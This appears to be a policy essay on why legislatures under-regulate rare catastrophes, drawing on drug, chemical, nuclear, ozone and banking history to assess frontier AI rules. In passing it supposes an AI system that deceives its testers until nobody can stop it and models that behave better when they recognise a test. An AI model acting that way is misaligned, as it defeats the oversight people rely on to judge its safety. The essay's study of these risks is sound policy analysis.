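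Numbing should mean that a campaigner gains little by warning that AI could kill a billion people rather than a thousand. It should be less of an obstacle to the American frontier AI laws, whose thresholds start at around 50 deaths, roughly the toll of a plane crash. But the evidence for numbing comes largely from experiments on donations, and legislators with expert staff may be less prone to it.

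Underdeterrence concerns companies more than voters. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent for very large harms. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets runs a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. In the worst cases, no court would be left to hear the claim. Underdeterrence is the most convincing of Wiener's three reasons when applied to AI, because it needs no assumptions about psychology. But it only explains why companies take too few precautions on their own, not why legislators fail to make them take more.

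Familiar dangers usually worry the public more than experts, but Wiener also thinks that rare catastrophes worry experts more than the public. AI researchers do not clearly fit this pattern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in 2024. Of these, 9 percent thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey. When the researchers were asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3 percent named existential risk.

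These results do not refute Wiener. The comparison with the public is about AI in general, and a researcher who worries most about criminals may also fear extinction. Only about one in twenty invited researchers completed the survey. Specialists in AI risk sound more alarmed, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Still, legislators have a reason to wait that Wiener's explanation leaves out, because they hear experts disagree about AI.

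*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, says the best case for early precaution is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. Governments usually improve rules by trial and error, which fails if the first error is final. Wiener also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, a point that opponents of AI regulation can fairly use. A technique for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it. Similarly, a rule that delayed powerful AI models might delay a vaccine.

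Asteroids are also the best counterexample to the theory. Large impacts are extremely rare, yet in 2022 NASA tested whether a spacecraft could change an asteroid's course. Wiener and Hamilton suggest that one capable country may protect the whole planet for its own safety and prestige. But the test was a spending programme that no industry had much reason to oppose. Wiener and Hamilton also note that countries still have no legal obligation to share what they know about an approaching asteroid.

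### What voters reward

Even a politician who understands a rare risk has to win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters or only for helping afterwards. They combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for nearly all of the 3,141 US counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood defences and hurricane planning.

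In simplified form, they estimated this equation for each county and election:

Vote = county + year + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote

"Vote" is the percentage won by the president's party. The county term removes lasting differences between places, such as a county's usual politics or its exposure to hurricanes, and the year term removes national swings. The regression therefore measures whether the party did better in a county when spending there rose. Healy and Malhotra used the logarithm of spending per person so that a few huge payments would not dominate the result.

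When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. In a separate national calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent rise in relief, about $122 million over four years, gained the party about 4,500 votes, or one vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not grants to local governments for work such as clearing debris.

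The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004, or almost $16 on relief for every $1 on preparedness.

Preparedness spending nevertheless saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra found that a 1 percent rise in this spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved $7.37 in one cycle. Counting later years too, and allowing for interest and depreciation, they put the total at about $15 per dollar. Their standard error implies a wide 95 percent range for the single-cycle figure, roughly $1.60 to $13. These figures are averages, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

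Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that voters neglect disaster preparedness because they have short memories. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when one president started and finished them. Whether voters benefit directly seems to matter more than how long they remember. But only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so we cannot tell from the study whether voters would reward preparedness spending that benefited them personally.

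The comparison with AI is imperfect because taxpayers fund levees, while developers would pay most of the direct cost of a frontier AI rule. Voters may like a precaution better when someone else pays for it. But politicians would still get little credit for preventing a disaster, and developers, unlike taxpayers, are few enough to organise against the rule.

### A 1 percent risk and a four-year term

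A disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 3.9 percent chance of happening during a four-year presidential term (1 − 0.99⁴). Over 50 years, the chance is almost 40 percent, so the country has good reason to prepare even though most presidents will never face the disaster in office.

Now suppose a rule would prevent the disaster, but a president who adopted it would lose one percentage point of the vote because the companies that pay for it would campaign against her. If the disaster happened without the rule, she would lose ten points. Her expected loss from doing nothing is 3.9 percent of ten points, or about 0.4 points. That is less than the one point she would certainly lose by adopting the rule, so if she cares only about re-election, she does nothing.

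This conclusion depends heavily on the probability. In this example the president should act once she believes the yearly risk is above about 2.6 percent. At 10 percent a year, the chance of disaster during her term is 34 percent and her expected loss is 3.4 points. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely within a few years should therefore expect self-interested politicians to act if they come to agree. The length of the term also matters, because a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can serve for 14 years, and a disaster with a 1 percent yearly risk has about a 13 percent chance of happening in that time.

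### Will society respond in time?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2023 that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed humanity would be inattentive to its risks. Governments had already held a summit on AI safety, Congress had held hearings and President Biden had signed an executive order, though AI had barely affected the economy. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI grew more powerful and evidence of danger accumulated. He saw a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would, before 2035, adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Stefan Schubert had made a similar argument in 2016, calling the assumption of inattention "sleepwalk bias".

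Barnett worried more about badly designed rules than about a lack of rules, and urged campaigners to focus on quality. Some readers replied that campaigners deserved much of the credit for the early response, and that the trend could reverse. Both sides have since gained evidence. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California and New York later passed frontier AI laws before any catastrophe had occurred.

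Barnett's prediction is reassuring only if a clear warning comes early enough for a rule to take effect before irreversible harm. Cyberattacks will probably meet this condition, since small attacks usually precede large ones. A pathogen may not, because the first successful release could be the catastrophe. Loss of control is harder to judge. Weaker systems can misbehave in ways that alert people, as several did in 2026, but a system able to deceive its testers might not visibly misbehave until nobody could stop it.

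People also have to agree on what the warning means. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how misinformation and political polarisation accompanied COVID-19, as large a focusing event as anyone could expect. After an AI-assisted attack, some politicians would blame the developer, and others the attacker or the victim's weak security.

Finally, the rule has to last after public alarm fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30 percent of residents put repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain so large a drop.

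## Historical cases: hazards regulated after a disaster and before one

Governments regulated some older technologies only after people had died, and others before the feared harm occurred. The table compares eight cases on five questions, counting only harm that had occurred by the date of the rule.

| Rule | What came first | Who had suffered | Who resisted | Time taken | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
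| US drug law, 1938 | A stalled bill, then a poisonous medicine | Over 100 patients | Medicine makers, publishers, apple growers | 5 years from the first bill, 8 months from the deaths | Evidence of safety before sale |
| US drug amendments, 1962 | Hearings on drug prices, then thalidomide | Thousands of infants, mostly abroad | Drug companies | 3 years from the hearings, 3 months from the scandal | Official approval and proof that a drug works |
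| US chemical disclosure law, 1986 | A gas leak in India | Over 2,500 dead | Manufacturers | 22 months from the leak | Public reports on chemicals |
| US nuclear laws, 1946 and 1954 | The atomic bomb | No users of nuclear power | Hardly any companies | 1 year from the bomb to the first law | State ownership, then licences |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | A warning from scientists | Nobody | Some researchers | 2 years from the warning | Safe containment in funded laboratories |
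| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | A prediction, then measured losses | Few identifiable people | Chemical producers, until 1986 | 13 years from the prediction | Halving output of the main chemicals |
| US asteroid survey, 2005 | Evidence of an ancient impact | Nobody | Nobody | 25 years from the evidence | A search by NASA |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | Strong scientific evidence | People worldwide, in ways hard to trace | Fuel producers and heavy users | 18 years from a clear scientific estimate | Small cuts by rich countries |

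### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the drug law of 1938

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. That year the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died in September and October, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), a medical history, puts the number at 105.

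The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, and the authorities recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The agency's only legal ground for seizing the product was its name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one contained none, so it was mislabelled. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

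A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 was already four years old when the deaths began. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, who helped draft the bill, recounts its history. Senator Royal Copeland introduced it in June 1933. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Publishers worried about their advertising revenue, and apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule official limits on pesticide residues. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it by the time of the deaths.

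Scholars often attribute regulation to tragedies, which is why Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin took up this case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). Balleisen and colleagues quote their complaint that the idea "remains virtually unexamined", and cite their point that the fact that a law followed a crisis does not show how the law came about. It helps to ask separately whether a law would have passed without the deaths, when, and with what provisions.

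Some law was likely even without the disaster. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt it during the five years. The disaster's effect on timing is harder to judge. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, says a public outcry pushed the bill through Congress, but Cavers thought the public barely knew about the bill. The New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, and months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. Cavers admits he is a biased judge, but he was writing within months of the events, and the FDA also has an interest in saying that the public demanded its powers.

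The disaster clearly changed the bill's content. Cavers thought the disaster could have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier drafts. After the deaths, Copeland proposed that no company could sell a new drug until officials had found that it was not unsafe, and the Senate agreed without debate. The final rule was slightly weaker than prior approval, because a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

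The deaths did much less to weaken the lobbies on other issues. In March 1938 Congress left drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, as the medicine makers wanted, although the commission could do little more than order most offenders to stop. In June the House sided with the apple growers, but a conference committee then partly reversed that decision. So Congress wrote a strict rule about the hazard that had just killed people, and settled the other issues much as it might have without the deaths. An AI-assisted poisoning could similarly lead to a strict rule on answering chemistry questions without changing how loss of control is regulated.

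According to Cavers, the industries did not kill the bill because they depended on customers' trust and feared that people would conclude they could not survive regulation. They therefore aimed for a law narrow enough to leave their business alone but good enough to satisfy the public. Some consumer advocates made this easier by dismissing the revised bill as "emasculated", and liberal groups that might have helped to stop worse changes mostly gave up on it.

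### Thalidomide and the amendments of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, he was mainly concerned with high prices and extravagant advertising. His bill did not have enough support in the Senate.

Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, was causing severe birth defects in Europe, Canada and elsewhere. Thousands of children were born with shortened or missing limbs. In the United States an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug because the company's evidence of its safety was mostly anecdotal. She repeatedly asked for more data, which kept the 60-day review limit from running out. But the company had already distributed the drug to about 1,200 American doctors for trials, and the FDA links 17 births of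 deformed infants to it.

Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962, and Congress unanimously passed a revised bill on 2 October. *Orphans in the Market* notes that most of the measures to increase price competition had been removed by then. The new law instead required companies to prove that a drug works, get consent from trial participants and wait for official approval before selling a drug.

Thalidomide was largely a near miss for Americans. An official used authority she already had to prevent most of the harm, and Congress still gave her agency more power. This offers some hope that legislators will act after a near miss. But photographs of injured children abroad had shown Americans what they had avoided, and few AI near misses come with comparable evidence.

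Critics think Congress fixed the wrong problem. In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson argue that thalidomide worked well as a sedative. It was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law. They are right that the requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the disaster. But ending the 60-day rule was relevant, because under that rule a less stubborn official might have let the drug through by doing nothing.

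*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the drug rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". Those rules entrenched animal safety tests, but thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the species that laboratories use most. If that is right, the favoured test could have missed the harm that had alarmed Congress. AI legislators who require a particular safety test also risk choosing one that misses the harm they are worried about.

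### Bhopal and the disclosure law of 1986

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. The plant's majority owner was Union Carbide, an American company. Wolf (1996), in *Fear and Loathing about the Public Right to Know*, puts the toll at more than 2,500 dead and over 200,000 injured, and later estimates of the deaths are higher. Nine months later, another Union Carbide plant leaked a toxic chemical in Institute, West Virginia, and more than 150 people needed medical attention. According to Montgomery (1986), in *Reducing the Risk of Chemical Accidents*, the two releases together turned Americans' attention to the risk in their own country.

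Before Bhopal, some states and cities already required companies to disclose hazardous chemicals, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Congress did have to renew Superfund, the programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, because the taxes that paid for it were about to expire. Supporters of disclosure attached their proposal to the renewal bill. In December 1985 the House voted 212 to 211 to make businesses report routine emissions with long-term health risks (Los Angeles Times, *The House*). An earlier version had covered only about 400 extremely toxic chemicals. LCV's *Superfund* (1985), a scorecard from an environmental campaign group, linked the vote to the public outcry over Bhopal.

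An unrelated dispute then delayed the disclosure rules. At the end of April 1986, the bill containing them was stuck in a conference committee, mainly over how to pay for the clean-up fund, according to *The 1985/1986 Amendments to the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (Natural Resources Law Center, 1986). The president signed the bill on 17 October 1986. The disclosure rules are in the part of the *Superfund Amendments and Reauthorization Act of 1986* (U.S. Congress, 1986) that deals with emergency planning and the community's right to know.

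Bhopal was the deadliest of these three disasters but led to the mildest law. It killed thousands and led mainly to a disclosure requirement, whereas about 100 deaths in 1937 led to something close to prior approval. One likely reason is that the dead at Bhopal were not American voters. Another is that requiring official approval for every chemical plant would have cost far more than requiring reports. Wolf nevertheless considers the disclosure law a surprising success. It also did not prevent a stricter rule four years later, when Congress told regulators in 1990 to make plants with dangerous chemicals run accident-prevention programmes.

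### Why some crises change more than others

A bill was already in progress or due before each of these disasters. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows and the wider findings of *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), which has ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The book describes responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to much tighter standards.

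In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a presentation on the same project, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that seem to make significant regulatory change more likely after a crisis. One is that the government has already worked on reforms that opponents blocked. The others are severe harm with clear victims and villains, a belief among the public that the same thing could happen to them, a persuasive story about the cause, and several crises close together.

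The Elixir deaths meet most of these conditions. A bill was already stalled in Congress, the victims included small children, and the company's owner told the public that he did not feel "any responsibility on our part". Bhopal seemed distant to Americans until the leak in West Virginia. Balleisen counts similar technology and institutions as a form of closeness, which matters for AI. If a foreign developer's model helped someone release a pathogen, American companies would say their own safeguards were better, and campaigners would reply that the models were much the same.

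Governments can also respond to a crisis without binding any company. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014), a presentation at the same conference, includes changes of personnel, reorganised agencies and money for research among the possible responses. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a BP drilling rig, killed eleven workers, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017, *Introduction*). The government broke up the agency responsible for offshore drilling and issued new safety rules, but Congress passed no major law on drilling safety. Four years later, Balleisen was still asking whether the change had been merely cosmetic. He warned that responses often take a decade or more. Some judgments about the response to AI incidents from 2026 will therefore be premature for years.

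### Nuclear power

The United States regulated civilian nuclear power before it had any nuclear power plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb, along with the plants that produced it, and created the Atomic Energy Commission to run the program. Congress mostly argued about whether the military or civilians should be in charge, and there was no reactor industry to object.

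This is early regulation only in a limited sense. No nuclear power station had harmed anyone, but two atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki a year earlier, so legislators already knew what the technology could do. They also wanted to keep it secret from other countries, which gave them a military reason for strict control whether or not they cared about reactor accidents.

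In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own nuclear reactors if they first got a license from the Atomic Energy Commission. But the commission also had the job of promoting nuclear power, and Congress did not separate the two roles until 1974.

Companies still hesitated because one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 a government study estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the worst estimated property damage alone.

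Wiener points out that companies take too little care over damage they could never pay for, a problem he calls underdeterrence. The problem is unusually strong in the nuclear case because Congress limited companies' liability by law. Licensing was supposed to make companies careful when lawsuits no longer could. AI developers might one day ask for a similar arrangement, and the nuclear example suggests that a government eager for the technology would be willing to agree.

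### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease or cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions.

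The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments and ruled out a few experiments altogether. A university that broke them could lose its grants. They did not legally bind companies spending their own money, although many companies chose to comply.

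Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in the late 1970s to extend the rules to everyone, but none passed. Scientists lobbied against them, and the experiments were starting to look safer. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a binding ordinance in 1977, which covered Harvard and MIT.

The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. Opponents of AI regulation can fairly point out that some of the world's best biologists overestimated a danger in their own field. Supporters can fairly answer that the precautions imposed little burden and that officials loosened them when the evidence improved. Officials could do so partly because the precautions were guidelines, which the NIH could revise much more easily than Congress could have repealed a statute. But because they were only guidelines, companies could also opt out.

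### Ozone and the interest of DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants or pumps. CFCs were harder to replace in other uses. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted further limits for years, along with other producers and their customers.

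British scientists reported in 1985 that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Antarctic losses played little part in the talks, because nobody had yet established their cause. The losses probably still made it harder for politicians to dismiss the problem.

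DuPont had changed its position in 1986 and supported an international limit. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. The company had worked on substitutes in the 1970s but shelved them because they cost more and customers had no reason to pay extra while CFCs were legal. An international limit would create a market for substitutes, in which DuPont had a head start. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, hoped to sell the substitute, whereas Stigler expected industries to use regulation to hold back substitutes.

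DuPont's interests explain why opposition to the treaty collapsed better than they explain why governments wanted a treaty. The company also feared lawsuits, and a purely American law would have helped its European competitors. But officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency had pushed for strict limits before DuPont agreed to any.

The Montreal Protocol addressed ozone loss, a very diffuse harm that exposes everyone to a little extra ultraviolet light. The diffuse-harm hypothesis would have predicted neglect. In a 2007 comparison of environmental treaties, Cass Sunstein cited official estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits. Because the benefits so far exceeded the costs, the country had good reason to act even if others did not, which made the usual collective action problem between governments much weaker.

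### Climate change and asteroids

Climate change, like ozone loss, comes from gases that build up in the atmosphere, and it threatens people everywhere, many of them not yet born. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, a range that held up well for decades. The evidence on warming was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when negotiators met in Montreal.

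Binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions took much longer and achieved much less. The climate treaty of 1992 contained no enforceable cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to reduce emissions by about 5 percent from 1990 levels, but the US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind, and the United States never joined. Canada joined and then withdrew without penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target. The European Union has required power stations and factories to hold emission permits since 2005, but at first it issued so many that the price fell almost to zero.

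Sunstein's figures help explain the difference. He cited one estimate that Kyoto would have cost the United States $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. Economists dispute such estimates, which depend heavily on how much weight they give to future generations, but a senator who believed them had no selfish reason to vote for the treaty. CFCs were a minor product with substitutes on the way, whereas fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Rules can therefore pass even when harm is diffuse, but diffuse harm is a far greater obstacle when prevention is expensive and most of the benefit goes to other countries or later generations.

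Asteroids are at the opposite extreme. Geologists found evidence in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, and in 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, partly because Congress had not provided enough money. The mandate is evidence that legislators can take a very rare catastrophe seriously, but it bound only a government agency, so it is not evidence that they will make an industry pay to prevent one.

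### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

The four cases of early action have several conditions in common, though none of the conditions appears in all four.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Asteroids | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership or funding | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Military interest | Yes | Little | No | Little | Yes |
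| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes | No producers | Yes, for now |
| Cheap substitute | No | No | For many uses | Not relevant | Only for some abilities |
| Measurable warning sign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Private investors pay for most frontier models, so officials cannot copy the NIH by attaching safety conditions to research grants. They can attach conditions to government contracts, but a developer with millions of other customers could turn a contract down.

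Governments have a military interest in AI, but its effect on regulation is hard to predict. In 1946, military interest in nuclear technology led to secrecy and state ownership. The export control order of June 2026 against two of Anthropic's models is somewhat similar. But a government that wants better AI than its rivals may also be reluctant to slow its own companies. Similarly, in the 1950s, the wish for a nuclear industry led to a cap on liability.

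Frontier AI has few producers, which makes a rule easier to write and enforce, but this may not last. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once a developer releases their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can count CFC factories. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but they matter more for training a model than for running a copy.

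No harmless product can fully replace a frontier model, but developers have something like a cheap substitute for some dangerous abilities. A company can train a model to refuse help with pathogens, or leave the most dangerous biology out of its training data, and lose few customers. Loss of control has no comparable fix, because the risk comes from the same independence that customers pay for in AI agents. A company that sold safety tools might profit from strict rules, as DuPont hoped to, but to get those rules passed it would need as much influence as the developers who would have to buy its tools.

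AI also has warning signs, but they are harder to interpret than ozone levels. Scientists in different countries could measure ozone with similar instruments and get similar results. AI developers often design their own tests for dangerous abilities, and experts disagree about which scores should worry a government. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. Judging by these comparisons, an early and strict rule is more likely for biological weapons than for loss of control.

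### Disasters that led to no law

These comparisons rest on eight famous cases. Five yes-or-no conditions allow 32 combinations, so eight cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Writers on AI also tend to choose the same examples. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites studies of the International Atomic Energy Agency, arms control verification and the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons.

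Famous cases overstate how often disasters lead to regulation. Suppose a country has 200 deadly accidents in a century and passes 12 major safety laws, ten of them soon after an accident. Then 83 percent of the laws followed a disaster, but only 5 percent of the disasters led to a law. Estimating how likely an AI accident is to bring regulation requires the second figure, but books about regulation mostly give the first.

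In 1977, an influenza strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union that was nearly identical to viruses from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly, so someone had almost certainly kept the old virus in a freezer, and it probably escaped through a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. By one common estimate, the resulting pandemic killed 700,000 people, nearly 300 times the early death count at Bhopal. No major law on laboratory safety followed. The deaths looked like ordinary flu deaths, no family could prove that an accident had killed a relative, and no company or laboratory took the blame. An AI-assisted pathogen could be just as hard to trace to its source.

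Forgotten cases also include dangers that governments ignored and that never caused harm. Around 2000, some technologists warned that tiny self-replicating machines might escape and consume the biosphere. No legislature banned such machines, and nobody has built one.

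## Financial stability: the closest rival model for catastrophic risk

Banking crises have much in common with the hazards that governments neglect. They are rare, and most of their victims are ordinary people who lose a job or part of a pension and have no lobby. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) counts only three modern American financial crises, in 1929–33, 1984–91 and 2007–10, so most presidents have never faced one.

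The legal scholar John Coffee thinks that even the usual defenders of investors do little to prevent these crises. Pension funds and unions may side with the banks, because safer banks may lend less and so create fewer jobs. He calls this kind of prevention a "political orphan" (Coffee 2012, *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*).

Yet American banks must get government permission to open, hold enough capital to absorb losses, and show examiners their confidential records. The American frontier AI laws require much less of developers. If governments can regulate banks this strictly despite weak public pressure, they might do the same for catastrophic AI risk, provided it resembles banking risk in the relevant ways.

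### Five properties of a threat to markets

Organised companies have a lot to lose from a financial crisis. A panic can destroy even a sound bank, so each bank has a reason to care how its rivals behave. During the panic of 1907, the New York Clearing House, a group of private banks, vouched for its members and lent them money. In return, banks had to cut ties with two speculators whose failed scheme had set off the panic, according to *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016), a history on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. But a bank that wants help in a panic may still fight limits on its profits, so the industry's exposure to panics creates more support for rescues than for restrictions.

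Financial regulators also have standing authority. In 1932 Congress let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend to businesses that could not borrow elsewhere in "unusual and exigent circumstances". According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed made 123 such loans, totaling $1.5 million, and then made no more for about 70 years. In 2008 it used the power again, and its emergency lending peaked at $710 billion.

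Market prices are better at showing that a panic has begun than at predicting one years ahead. When investors doubt a bank, its shares fall and it has to pay more to borrow, sometimes within hours. *Financial Liberalizations, Booms, and Crashes* (Grimm, Schularick and Verner, 2026) covers banking rules in 18 rich countries since the Second World War. When a government loosened rules that directly limited lending, the chance of a financial crisis over the next eight years rose by 10 percentage points. Yet credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, did not rise in the short run, which suggests that investors were not worried while the danger was growing.

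Financial regulators also have the advantage of remembering an earlier crisis. When two American banks failed in March 2023, most of the officials in charge had lived through the 2008 financial crisis and knew what a wider panic could do.

Finally, the government expects to pay when a bank fails. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits of up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. Losses that would otherwise be spread across thousands of depositors therefore fall on one agency, which gives it a reason to inspect banks. Banks pay into the FDIC's fund, so prudent banks also have a reason to want careless ones inspected.

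### From the panic of 1907 to the laws of 1934

The United States had no central bank in 1907, so the banker J.P. Morgan decided which companies to save. He had his team spend half a day studying the books of the Knickerbocker Trust, the country's second-largest trust company, then refused to lend to it. Its closure spread the panic. The economy, already in recession, eventually shrank by more than 10 percent.

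Congress responded in 1908 with a temporary fix for currency shortages and a commission to study reform. The Boston Fed's *Financial Reform in the 20th Century* calls this response "feeble". After two years the commission had not agreed on a plan, so its chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, took three Wall Street bankers and a Treasury official to a private club in Georgia. They hid the purpose of the trip by saying they were going duck hunting, and drafted a plan for a central bank controlled by its member banks.

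The plan stalled in the Senate because of objections to the bankers' role. Democrats then kept most of the design but added a controlling board in Washington, which the president would appoint. Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in December 1913, six years after the panic. The companies with the most to lose had helped design the new system but did not get the control they wanted.

The laws of the 1930s also took years. Stock prices collapsed in October 1929, but the Senate did not start its main investigation until March 1932. The investigation made little progress for eleven months because bankers refused to hand over their records. Then the Senate committee hired Ferdinand Pecora, a former prosecutor, who called famous bankers to testify.

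According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Subcommittee on Senate Resolutions 84 and 239 (The Pecora Committee)*, the Pecora hearings were on the front pages of newspapers across the country every day. Charles Mitchell, the chairman of National City Bank, admitted selling shares to a relative at a loss to avoid income tax. Days later, an investor named Edgar Brown described how the bank's brokers had shamed him out of selling before he lost everything. Until then, the crash had produced statistics about unemployment and falling prices, but the hearings gave legislators an identifiable victim in Brown and a villain in Mitchell.

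The Banking Act of June 1933 separated ordinary banks from those that dealt in securities and created the FDIC. Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)* explains that small rural banks wanted deposit insurance, while large banks expected to subsidise them. President Roosevelt threatened a veto, but the public strongly supported insurance after a wave of bank closures, and the small banks won. A year later, Congress passed a law regulating stock exchanges.

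### The crisis of 2008 and the failures of 2023

The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act set stricter rules for banks with more than $50 billion in assets, including tests of whether they could survive a severe recession. It also created a consumer protection agency and, through the Volcker Rule, restricted banks' trading on their own account.

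Dodd-Frank weakened emergency powers as well, because the public hated bailouts. The Fed could no longer lend to rescue a single company, and it needed the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency lending programme.

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest bank rules from $50 billion to $250 billion, with support from both parties. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, Coffee (2018) agreed that $50 billion had probably been too low, but warned that $250 billion might be too high. Countrywide, a mortgage lender at the centre of the 2008 crisis, had assets between the two thresholds.

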